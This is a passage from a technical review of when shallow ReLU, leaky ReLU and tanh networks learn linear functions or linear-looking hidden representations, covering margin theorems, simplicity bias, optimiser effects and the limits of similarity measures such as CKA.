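The even part of f cancels, which leaves a linear function. Because -x is also a sample, with the opposite label, the new value of y f(x) is the average of the old values at x and -x. An average can't be lower than both values, so the margin does not shrink. Lyu and colleagues also show that any network with the largest possible margin must be linear, and that its boundary is that of the largest-margin linear classifier.

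Training is not guaranteed to find this solution. Lyu and colleagues give a symmetric data set on which a nonlinear network with a smaller margin also satisfies the conditions for a final state of training. They prove that sufficiently small starting weights lead to the linear solution instead. Once the units have lined up, the network behaves like one with two hidden units. These two units then turn from the average of yx towards the direction with the largest margin.

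The proof requires at least one unit in each group. With m hidden units, the chance that all of them land in the same group is 2^(1-m), which is one half for two units but about one in 500 for ten. The proof also requires some technical conditions, such as that no sample is exactly at right angles to the average of yx.

### Three points that make the margin needlessly small

Without symmetry, a straight boundary can be a poor choice even on separable data. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three positive samples to any separable data set can lead training to a linear boundary although a bent one would have a larger margin. Let w* now be the direction, of length 1, with the largest margin on the original data, and let q be a direction at right angles to it. The added samples are

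Hw*, εw* + Kq and εw* - Kq,

where H and K are large and ε is small. The first sample lies far inside the positive side. The other two lie far apart, very close to the boundary.

For example, let the original samples be (1, 0), which is positive, and (-1, 0), which is negative. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, two of the added samples are (0.01, 10) and (0.01, -10). The best straight boundary through the origin is the vertical axis, and it passes within 0.01 of both. But four leaky ReLU units can compute a multiple of

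x1 + |x2|/11,

whose slightly bent boundary is at least 0.9 away from every sample. If a is 0.1 and the sums of squared weights are equal, its margin is about 45 times that of a single leaky ReLU unit that receives x1.

Training does not find the bent boundary because that boundary would require units to turn towards q or -q, and none do. The distant sample Hw* dominates the average of yx, so early in training all units turn towards w* or away from it. The other two added samples pull the positive units in opposite sideways directions, and these pulls cancel.

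The network ends up computing a multiple of a single leaky ReLU unit, s(w*·x), so its boundary is straight but its output is nonlinear. Late in training, the samples nearest the boundary have the greatest influence, and here they are all positive. The positive units respond to them with a slope of 1 and the negative units with a slope of a, so the positive units grow faster and eventually dominate. If a is 0.1, the final input gradient is ten times larger on the positive side than on the negative side.

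The straight boundary given by w* has the largest margin of any linear classifier, but the network has enough units to represent nonlinear classifiers with larger margins. A straight boundary is therefore not evidence that nonlinearity would have been useless for the task. It may only reflect the directions in which the units happened to line up.

### One group for each class

Plain ReLU networks can also form two tight groups on asymmetric data, but their boundary is then usually not straight. Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, studied data in which any two samples from the same class are less than 90 degrees apart (their inner product is positive) and any two from different classes are at least 90 degrees apart (their inner product is zero or negative). Any sample could then serve as the weight vector of a linear classifier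 that separates the classes, except that samples at exactly 90 degrees to it would fall on the boundary.

This condition is much stricter than ordinary linear separability. Raw images rarely meet it, because when pixel values are never negative, two images have a positive inner product if any pixel is above zero in both.

Phuong and Lampert need the stricter condition because a ReLU unit learns only from the samples that activate it, whereas a linear unit learns from all samples. On less structured data, ReLU units can easily get stuck in many different directions. On orthogonally separable data, with small starting weights, each unit becomes active for all positive samples and no negative ones, active for all negative samples and no positive ones, or inactive for every sample, in which case it stops learning. After that, any changes in which samples activate the unit don't affect learning.

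From then on, the network learns like two separate linear networks, one for each class. The result is similar to the case of inputs at right angles discussed earlier, but the samples within a class can now overlap. Up to an overall factor, the network's output approaches

f(x) = b ReLU(w₊·x) - c ReLU(w₋·x),

where b and c are not negative. The vector w₊ is the shortest one that gives every positive sample a score of at least 1, and w₋ does the same for the negative samples. This is what the minimisation problem for leaky ReLU gives when a is zero.

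Consider positive samples at (1, 0) and (1, 1) and negative samples at (0, -1) and (-1, -1). The shortest vectors are w₊ = (1, 0) and w₋ = (0, -1), and the two groups end up equally strong, so the output is proportional to

ReLU(x1) - ReLU(-x2).

A matched linear network learns a multiple of x1 + x2. The two networks assign the same classes in three of the plane's four quadrants. In the upper left quadrant, where x1 is negative and x2 is positive, the linear network's diagonal boundary continues, while the ReLU network outputs zero everywhere. No training sample lies inside that quadrant, so the difference does not affect training accuracy.

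The input gradient distinguishes the ReLU network from the linear one. At the positive samples, the ReLU network's output depends only on x1, so its gradient is proportional to (1, 0). At the negative samples, its gradient is proportional to (0, 1). The gradient is constant within each class, but only the linear network has the same gradient for both classes.

The silent region disappears only if w₊ and w₋ point in exactly opposite directions, as they do on symmetric data. In two dimensions, the silent region is a wedge whose angle is 180 degrees minus the angle between w₊ and w₋. A leaky ReLU network with the same two weight vectors would have a straight boundary whatever the angle between them.

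Phuong and Lampert tested their theorem on 500 samples with 20 inputs, chosen so that w₊ and w₋ were not opposite. They trained 100 ReLU units by ordinary gradient descent in small batches, after multiplying the starting weights by 0.05. The trained weight vectors lay almost entirely in a single plane, along two main directions. Most had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction. In a linear network, the weight vectors would approach a single line. A four-layer ReLU network, which the theorem does not cover, also formed two main directions in each hidden layer.

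In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) described how this affects the hidden layer's activity. In neural collapse, which researchers often see late in training, all samples of a class produce almost the same activity in the last hidden layer. Min and colleagues proved a weaker form for orthogonally separable data. Samples of the same class produce activity in the same direction, though its strength can differ, and the two classes produce activity at right angles because no unit responds to both.

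In a linear network trained for long enough on two classes, the hidden activity vectors for the two classes are 180 degrees apart instead of 90. A 90-degree angle shows that the hidden units are nonlinear, but not that the network computes a nonlinear function, since a ReLU network that learns a linear function from symmetric data also produces this angle.

Min and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes, but only if each unit's starting weights already favour a class and the data meet a further condition. They also report that simple real data approximately satisfy orthogonal separability and show the predicted patterns.

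### More inputs than samples

Data can also be separable just because there are many more input dimensions than samples. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for regression, in which the network must match numerical targets. The inputs are random and the targets can be any positive or negative numbers of comparable size. The samples are linearly independent, so a linear network could match every target exactly.

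They trained a network with two ReLU units, one with its output weight fixed at 1 and the other at -1. They proved that, with high probability, the positive unit ends up doing linear regression on the samples with positive targets, and the negative unit on those with negative targets. For inputs with equal variance, their proof requires the number of inputs to be at least a large constant times the square of the number of samples, and larger still if the targets differ greatly in size.

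The split can occur in the first step. Random samples with many inputs are nearly at right angles, so learning from one hardly affects the response to another. Suppose both units start with a sum of 0.01 for a sample whose target is -1. The network's output is zero, so its error is 1. If a step changes each unit's sum for this sample by a tenth of the error, the positive unit's sum falls to -0.09 and the negative unit's rises to 0.11. The positive unit now outputs zero for this sample and stops learning from it, while the negative unit keeps learning until the network's output reaches the target.

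This result depends on starting weights that make both units active for every sample. With random starting weights, a positive unit may be inactive at first for a sample with a positive target. In simulations with a single ReLU unit, Lai and colleagues found that the unit stayed inactive for such a sample and never fitted it. This is less likely in a network with many units because another unit may be active for the sample.

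The two final weight vectors are nearly at right angles, since each is mostly a combination of the samples in its own group. Both units therefore output zero on about a quarter of new Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, which makes the network's output exactly zero. A linear network trained on the same samples would almost never output zero. The two networks can therefore differ substantially on new inputs even when both match every training target.

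Gaussian inputs centred on zero can thus lead to either kind of solution. If the targets follow a linear rule and there are very many samples, the data are almost symmetric, and a ReLU network with small starting weights learns a linear function. If there are many more input dimensions than samples, hardly any sample has a near mirror image, and the two-unit network learns a separate linear piece for each sign of the target. An experimenter could look for the transition by increasing the number of samples while keeping the network and input distribution fixed.

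### Conditions and outcomes

The table lists theorems and experiments for networks with one hidden layer. The row for symmetric data and plain ReLU comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on exact learning dynamics.

| Activation | Symmetric data | Other features of the data | Starting weights | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Not required | Separable | Small | Straight boundary as far as the data can show, in experiments | Sarussi and colleagues |
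| Leaky ReLU | Not required | Separable points in a plane | Large | Curved boundary, in an experiment | Sarussi and colleagues |
| Leaky ReLU | Yes | Separable | Small | Linear output, largest margin | Lyu and colleagues |
| Leaky ReLU | No | Separable, with three added points | Small | Straight boundary, nonlinear output, needlessly small margin | Lyu and colleagues |
| ReLU | Yes | Separable | Small | Linear output | Zhang and colleagues |
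| ReLU | Not required | Orthogonally separable | Small | One linear piece per class; straight boundary only if the two weight vectors are opposite | Phuong and Lampert |
| ReLU, two units | No | Random, many more inputs than samples | Small, with every sample active | One linear piece for each sign of the target | Lai and colleagues |

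## Does a network stay linear when the data also contain nonlinear features?

Features are properties of the input that help to predict its class. Many data sets contain both linear features, which need only a flat boundary, and nonlinear features, which need a bent one. Networks trained by gradient descent usually learn the linear features first. If errors remain, they normally then use their nonlinearity. If a linear feature already classifies every sample correctly, they may not use the nonlinear features, even ones that would give a larger margin. Most proofs of this order concern linear networks or the very beginning of training. The order can also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

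### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier can explain in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of samples. Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits by which a prediction reduces uncertainty about the label. If two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier provides 1 bit per sample, one that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, and guessing provides none.

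Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

I(F; Y) - I(F; Y | L),

where I(F; Y) is the information that F provides about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is what F adds if we already know L. For example, suppose the linear classifier is right on 80% of samples, and the network is right on the same samples and on half of the others. The network then provides 0.53 bits, and the linear classifier explains 0.26 of them.

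Nakkiran and colleagues trained ReLU networks on four tasks that no linear classifier solves completely. Three used images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the fourth, the label depended on a linear function of 100 inputs plus a sine wave in another direction. The table shows how much the linear classifier explained when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. The last column gives the same measure for a classifier that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes at random.

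| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Explained by the linear classifier | Explained by the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0-4 or 5-9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| First or last five CIFAR-10 classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Linear function plus sine wave | 80% | 74% | 27% |

(The paper's main text assigns the 80% and 31% to the task in the third row. But a random classifier with 58% accuracy could explain only about 3%, so these figures must belong to the second.)

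Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier explains almost all of the network's early performance, but 20% to 26% of that early performance remains unexplained. The random classifier is also a weak comparison, because real classifiers of any kind tend to fail on the same ambiguous images. A nonlinear classifier of equal accuracy would be a fairer comparison.

Later in training, the networks became more accurate than the linear classifier, but the amount of their performance that it explained stayed about the same, even when training continued until the networks fitted every training sample. The networks therefore kept most of what the linear classifier got right, and their gains came from other inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model can keep a good early solution while overfitting in this way, but only for a linear model on simplified data.

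This measure depends only on predicted labels, so it does not show that the decision boundary is straight. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, the samples lie almost on a line in the plane. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, but the boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the samples.

### Why learning starts out linear

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that a network's outputs, and not only the labels it assigns, can stay close to those of a linear model early in training. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and most common activation functions, trained by gradient descent on the squared error.

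The simplest case is a ReLU network in which only the input weights change. A training step on one sample also changes the output for other samples. For two samples x and z, this effect is proportional to x·z multiplied by the share of hidden units that are active for both. If the starting weights are random, the share is

(180 - θ)/360,

where θ is the angle between the samples in degrees. In a linear network, all units respond to every sample, so only x·z matters.

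With many independent inputs, almost any two samples are nearly at right angles, so the share is close to a quarter. With 100 inputs, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.1 in size, and a cosine of 0.1 gives a share of 0.266. The ReLU network therefore learns almost like a linear model with a lower learning rate. The share is one half when a sample is paired with itself, but this matters little if there are many more samples than inputs.

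In this case, the hidden units need not line up as they do when the starting weights are very small. They can keep pointing in nearly random directions while their nonlinearities average out. An experimenter would then not find two tight groups of units, even though the network's output is nearly linear.

The theorem requires inputs that average zero and consist of independent random quantities without extreme values, possibly mixed by a linear map. A few directions can't account for most of the variation. The numbers of samples and hidden units must both be somewhat larger than the input dimension d, and training the output weights of a ReLU network requires more than d² hidden units. The labels can be arbitrary as long as their size is limited. If no linear function predicts them, the network and the linear model both learn almost nothing in this phase.

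The guarantee lasts for a number of steps proportional to d log d divided by the learning rate. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in all directions, this is long enough for the linear model to come close to its best solution. After that, the network can reduce the error much further only by using its nonlinearity. While the guarantee holds, the network and the linear model agree on typical inputs but may differ on unusual ones.

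When the output weights also change, the simpler model that approximates a ReLU network must include a term that depends on the length of the input vector, so it is no longer strictly linear. Hu and colleagues showed that this term matters if the target itself depends on the input's length. For odd activation functions such as tanh, the term is zero.

In a test with 50 inputs, a network with 256 hidden units and an activation function similar to tanh was trained on labels from a smaller nonlinear network. The trained network's error was indistinguishable from the linear model's for the first 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the trained network continued to improve. Networks with four hidden layers also followed a linear model for about 1,000 steps when they learned to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of horses, although the theorem doesn't cover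 networks that deep or data of that kind.

### One linear feature and 49 nonlinear ones

A network gains less from leaving the linear phase if a linear feature already predicts every label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using constructed data with 50 coordinates per sample. The first coordinate was linear, lying between 0.1 and 1 for positive samples and between -1 and -0.1 for negative ones. Each of the other 49 was divided into five bands, or slabs, that alternated between the two classes. One slab coordinate is also enough to classify every sample, but the predicted class must switch at four points along it. The researchers then rotated the data at random, so that no single input corresponded to one coordinate.

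They tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing a coordinate's value in each sample with that coordinate's value from a random sample. This keeps the range of values but removes their connection to the label. They scored the outputs by AUC, which is 1 if every positive sample gets a higher output than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the outputs are unrelated to the classes.

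Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00 and did not change the distribution of output sizes. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units and data with 249 slab coordinates. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

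Using all the coordinates would have given a much larger margin. One classifier that does this adds up the distance from each of the 50 coordinates to its nearest switching point, counted as positive in the positive bands and negative in the others. This sum classifies every sample correctly, and its boundary is at least 0.7 away from all of them, compared with 0.1 for the linear coordinate alone. A network with biases needs only 149 ReLU units to compute the sum, so the 2,000-unit network could have used its nonlinearity to get a larger margin, but training did not produce such a classifier. Shah and colleagues found that small changes along the linear coordinate made the trained networks fail.

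They also proved a version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and small starting weights. In the simplified data, the linear coordinate equals the label, the slab coordinate is 0 for negative samples and either 1 or -1 for positive ones, and all other coordinates are noise. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost all new samples correctly, and its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate.

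The slab weights stay small because samples pull them in opposite directions. Every sample that activates a hidden unit pushes the unit's weight on the linear coordinate the same way. On the slab coordinate, the pushes from positive samples at 1 and -1 nearly cancel, and negative samples at 0 have no effect. By the time the slab weights could grow, little error remains. The final weights make the output roughly equal to the linear coordinate, although only about half of the units are active for each class.

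### When the simple feature is wrong or nonlinear

A network can also keep relying on a linear feature even when it misclassifies some samples. In another data set of 40,000 samples, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of them, which limits a linear classifier to 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates, now with seven slabs each, still predicted every label. The best networks from a search over 180 training settings reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on new samples, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet they classified 98% to almost 100% of the training samples correctly, because they had memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs.

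One possible reason is that once the network uses the linear coordinate, its errors are concentrated in about 4,000 samples, so few samples still contribute to learning. Networks that had only the slabs to learn could use all 40,000. Remaining errors can therefore lead a network to use its nonlinearity, but they do not ensure that it finds the right nonlinear feature.

With more data, a network might start using more complex features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning with finding the shortest description of the labels. A complex feature takes longer to describe, so it is worth using only if it corrects enough errors, and a larger dataset has more errors to correct. On partly artificial data, they found that networks switched features in the same order as ideal compressors.

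Shah and colleagues' networks seem to switch later than this theory would suggest. Listing the 4,000 undetermined labels individually takes 4,000 bits. One slab coordinate would determine them all, and specifying its direction and six switching points to 10 bits each takes fewer than 600 bits, so an ideal compressor would already have switched. This is a rough count, and a feature's complexity for a network may differ from the length of its description.

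Networks tend to rely on the simplest available feature, which need not be linear. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates. The networks relied only on the five-slab coordinate, which requires a strongly nonlinear function. The researchers also made images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a 1 above a truck. Four convolutional networks, a type designed for images, used only the digits, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

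The network's reliance on the linear coordinate did not change when the activation function was tanh or leaky ReLU, or when the starting weights were multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. Sarussi and colleagues found curved boundaries with large starting weights, but their weights had a standard deviation of 30. A common standard choice for 50 inputs is about 0.2, and ten times that is only about 2. Earlier training did make a difference. When Shah and colleagues started from a network that already used the slabs and then added the linear coordinate, the network began to use the new coordinate but still depended partly on the slabs.

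Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers built for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They propose one for networks with one hidden layer.

### From one plateau to the next

Researchers have tried to explain the order of learning by the shape of the error as a function of the weights. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some directions. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, so a network with small starting weights begins near one and learns slowly at first. In saddle-to-saddle learning, the network leaves this saddle, improves quickly, slows down near another, and repeats this pattern until it fits the data.

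The theory is most complete for linear networks. With small starting weights, a linear network learns the patterns that connect inputs to outputs one at a time, starting with the strongest, and each adds one to the rank of the product of the weight matrices. A linear network with a single output has only one such pattern to learn. Because a linear network's output remains a linear function of its inputs throughout training, these proofs explain why learning happens in stages but not when a nonlinear network begins to use its nonlinearity.

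For nonlinear networks, the strongest results on depth concern the first saddle. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Near the first saddle, all the hidden sums are small, so the network is almost linear and responds only to the linear part of the target. Let Γ be the length of the average of yx, where y is the target, and suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε while the others start at normal size. The time to leave the saddle is then proportional to

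- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- 1/(Γ ε^(r-2)) if r is 3 or more.

Making the starting weights ten times smaller therefore makes the wait ten times longer with three small layers and a hundred times longer with four. The total number of layers does not affect this scaling. The predictions closely matched simulations.

In Rawal and DeWeese's theory, the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, but a network with one output does not learn them one after another at this stage. Their linear parts add up to a single direction, and the network's response grows along it. This also helps to explain Shah and colleagues' results. In their first data set, the average of yx is 0.55 for the linear coordinate and zero for every slab coordinate, so the slabs do not contribute to Γ at all. (The theorem does not strictly apply, because it covers a different kind of target.)

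Deep ReLU networks can be nonlinear from the start. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that on the fastest route away from the first saddle, the later layers have weight matrices close to rank one, and ReLU changes little there. The earliest layers can have a higher rank, and in one example the first has rank two. The proof guarantees near-linearity only very far into a network. If the constant in its bound is 1, the guarantee that ReLU changes the squared size of a layer's activity by less than 10% begins after about 6,500 layers. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that later saddles add complexity step by step.

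Proofs that go beyond the first saddle require other restrictions. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves that a network can learn parts of a nonlinear target in sequence, but only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using one hidden layer and a modified form of training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) presents a broader framework in which a solution is simple if a few hidden units can express it. Such a solution need not be linear, since even one ReLU unit computes a nonlinear function.

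### The optimiser can change the order

Shah and colleagues got the same result with plain SGD as with Adam and RMSProp, two optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that the optimiser did matter for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on clusters of Gaussian points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary with a needlessly small margin, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam can therefore help a network use its nonlinearity on some data, but it doesn't seem to do so in general.

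Muon, an optimiser that developers have recently adopted for large language models, makes a more basic change. It splits the update to each weight matrix into separate directions and makes them all about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares it with gradient descent. For a linear network with one hidden layer and small starting weights, the paper gives proofs, credited largely to earlier work, that gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in time proportional to 1/s. A simplified form of Muon takes time proportional to √s.

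If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one four times faster. Simplified Muon starts learning both at once and finishes the weaker one in half the time of the stronger, because the weights in both layers grow at a constant rate and their product therefore grows with the square of time. So even in linear networks, learning patterns one after another depends on both the network and gradient descent.

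The evidence for nonlinear networks comes from experiments. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position also revealed the label. With SGD, the network relied mostly on the digit's shape for a long time. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the shape. On digits without the added pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the pixel had been faint in training, but Muon did better if it had been bright.

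Here, SGD favoured the digits' shapes, although the pixel positions follow a simpler rule. A linear classifier can read the label from the positions as long as the digits do not cover the pixels, but it makes some mistakes on the shapes. The strength of a feature in the data evidently matters, as well as the shape of the boundary it requires. The experiment does not show whether Muon makes a network more nonlinear, since linear classifiers can also use much of the information in the shapes. A more direct test would be to train Shah and colleagues' networks with Muon and shuffle the slab coordinates.

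The optimiser can also change the hidden layers of a purely linear network. Dragutinović and colleagues trained one such network with SGD and another with simplified Muon to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all representing the same four items. Both networks perfectly fitted the 14 of 49 combinations used in training, but only the one trained with SGD was also correct on the other 35. Its shared hidden layer had a rank of about four, one for each item, while the layer trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank.

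## Do matching hidden units prove a shared mechanism, and do differing ones disprove it?

Neither inference is reliable on its own. Two linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden units, and a linear and a nonlinear network can have almost the same hidden layer but compute different functions. Hidden units are better evidence if training keeps the weights small, or if we know that the nonlinear units affect the output.

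### One linear function, two hidden layers

Baldi and Hornik's rule replaces a linear network's weights W1 and W2 with A W1 and W2 A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. This leaves the output unchanged but can change the hidden units considerably. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs can copy x1 and x2 to its hidden units and then to its outputs. A second network's hidden units can compute x1 + 2x2 and x2 instead. Its first output is then the first hidden unit minus twice the second, and its second output is the second hidden unit, so it also returns x1 and x2.

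| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden responses to (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Hidden responses to (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Angle between these responses | 90° | 27° |
| Contributions to output 1 for (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Contributions to output 1 for (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 2, -2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 12 |

The population count for the first output changes too. The first hidden unit contributes most for input (1, 0) in the original network but for (0, 1) in the transformed one. The output for (0, 1) should be zero, and the second unit cancels the first unit's contribution, so cancelling units can appear in a purely linear network.

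### Small weights restrict the hidden layer

Reaching the lowest error barely constrains the hidden responses of a two-layer linear network, but also minimising the sum of its squared weights fixes how similar the responses to different samples are. Braun and colleagues measure this with a similarity matrix, which contains the inner product of the hidden responses to every pair of samples. Making the product W2 W1 as small as possible does not fix this matrix. Minimising the sum of the squared hidden responses and squared output weights does, but the resulting matrix generally differs from the one obtained by minimising the squared weights.

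The original network in the table has the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Rotating its hidden layer keeps that sum and the 90-degree angle, but mixes the roles of the two units.

Braun and colleagues also found that random noise in the weights might favour such solutions. The expected error from this noise grows with the squared hidden responses and squared output weights, so the networks that tolerate it best all have the same similarity matrix. Tolerating noise in the inputs does not fix the matrix, because the resulting error depends only on W2 W1. Accuracy on new data does not fix it either.

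In the circle experiments, Feng and colleagues' random search has no evident bias toward small weights, so even two of their linear networks may not have matching hidden layers. But random weights in a wide layer roughly preserve the similarities between inputs. Two networks could therefore have similar hidden layers because both preserve the similarities between the images, rather than because they learned the same solution.

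### ReLU networks have the same freedom

Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes can give the network a similarity matrix unrelated to the task.

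*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such changes for networks with one hidden layer. It proves that a broad class of these changes consists of adding, duplicating and rescaling hidden responses. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit has a bend where its summed input is zero. If several units bend at the same inputs, their bends add up in the output and may cancel. A bend that does not cancel is essential, so every such network that computes the same function must have at least one unit there, and all other units are auxiliary.

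Theiss and colleagues tested this on the XOR task. Gradient descent found six networks with two ReLU units, and these networks fell into two families with different output functions. By adding units, the researchers built networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also built networks that computed different functions but had highly correlated similarity matrices.

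The possible variation in the similarity matrix grows with width until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. With P samples and at least P - 1 inputs, the samples can usually vary independently. A ReLU network can then have a similarity matrix whose correlation with almost any chosen matrix is as close to 1 or -1 as we like. This takes at most P(P - 1)/2 - 1 more units than the function needs, which is two for three samples.

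Requiring the smallest possible weights can again remove this freedom. The auxiliary units disappear, and under some further conditions the similarity matrix is unique regardless of the network's width.

This theory is hard to apply to a linear function, which has no essential bends. In ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) = z, the two bends cancel. A ReLU network can compute x1 with one such pair, using z = x1, or by adding the pairs for x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 and halving the result. The units bend in different places in each case. So we can't tell where a ReLU network's units bend from the fact that it computes a linear function without also knowing something about its weights. If it has one output, no biases and the smallest possible weights, all its units must point along the same line, as they do after training on symmetric data.

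### A near-perfect match with two meanings

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend a score called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y contain the responses of two hidden layers, with one row per sample and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version of the score is

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|),

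where |...| is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two similarity matrices are equal up to an overall factor.

Suppose four samples have z = 2, 1, -1 and -2. One network has a single linear hidden unit that gives z, and another has two ReLU units that give ReLU(z) and ReLU(-z). The CKA between these hidden layers is 0.995. The ReLU network computes z, as a linear network does, if its output weights are 1 and -1, but it computes |z| if they are both 1, so 2 and -2 give the same output. The CKA is the same in both cases because changing the output weights doesn't change the hidden layer.

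*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But "functional" there refers to what a decoder could extract from a hidden layer, not what the network's own output weights compute from it.

### Tanh units can look linear because they saturate

The choice of activation function affects the hidden layer even when the networks solve the task equally well. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained tanh and ReLU networks with one hidden layer on four clusters of points, two in each class. They usually trained only the input weights and fixed the output weights at 1 or -1, but training the output weights too gave essentially the same results.

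They compared the similarity matrix of the hidden responses with those of the inputs and the target outputs. Input alignment is high if the hidden layer keeps the arrangement of the clusters, and target alignment is high if it mainly reflects the two classes. They also tested whether a linear classifier could use the hidden responses to divide the four clusters in other ways, which measures how much information remains beyond the trained labels.

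In the simplest task, the cluster centres were random points, so a flat boundary could separate them however they were labelled. The trained classes were easy to read from both the tanh and the ReLU networks. The tanh networks had high target alignment and lost information about other ways of dividing the clusters during training. The ReLU networks had higher input alignment, and these other divisions became easier to read from them.

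The difference arises from how each hidden unit learns. Gradient descent pushes a unit's input weights towards or away from each cluster, and the strength of the push depends on the slope of the activation function at the unit's current sum. Suppose a unit has a positive output weight and the network's errors on all clusters are equally large. The pushes are then as follows:

| Cluster | Class | Unit's current sum | Linear | Tanh | ReLU |
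|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 2 | + | -0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 3 | - | -0.5 | -1 | -0.79 | 0 |
| 4 | - | -0.5 | -1 | -0.79 | 0 |

The unit initially responds more strongly to cluster 1 than to cluster 2, although both belong to the same class. If the cluster centres are at right angles, a linear unit keeps this difference while its response to the class as a whole grows. A tanh unit is already saturated for cluster 1, so it learns mostly from the other clusters and the difference shrinks. A ReLU unit learns only from cluster 1, so the difference grows.

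Alleman and colleagues point out that a linear network's weights would change only along the direction that separates the classes. The tanh units also aligned with this direction, while some ReLU units separated the classes and others responded mainly to a single cluster.

To find out which part of tanh causes its high target alignment, the researchers tried a function that is zero below 0, rises in a straight line to 1, and is flat above that. It bends at zero, like ReLU, but is flat on both sides, like tanh. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. Tanh's high target alignment therefore comes more from saturation, which is a nonlinear effect, than from its nearly straight middle section.

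A tanh network's hidden layer can therefore resemble a linear network's for two opposite reasons. Its units may be working in their nearly linear range, or they may have saturated, making their responses more uniform within each class. The units' individual outputs show which is the case, while the similarity matrix alone does not.

In a second set of tasks, Alleman and colleagues varied how separable the classes were. At a separability of 0, the centres formed an XOR pattern, and at 1 they were all equally far apart. Above a small threshold of separability, tanh networks discarded most of the input structure. This threshold was higher when the training samples were noisier. In ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually with separability, and clear traces of the input structure always remained. Convolutional networks trained on photographs showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU,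 though its size varied.

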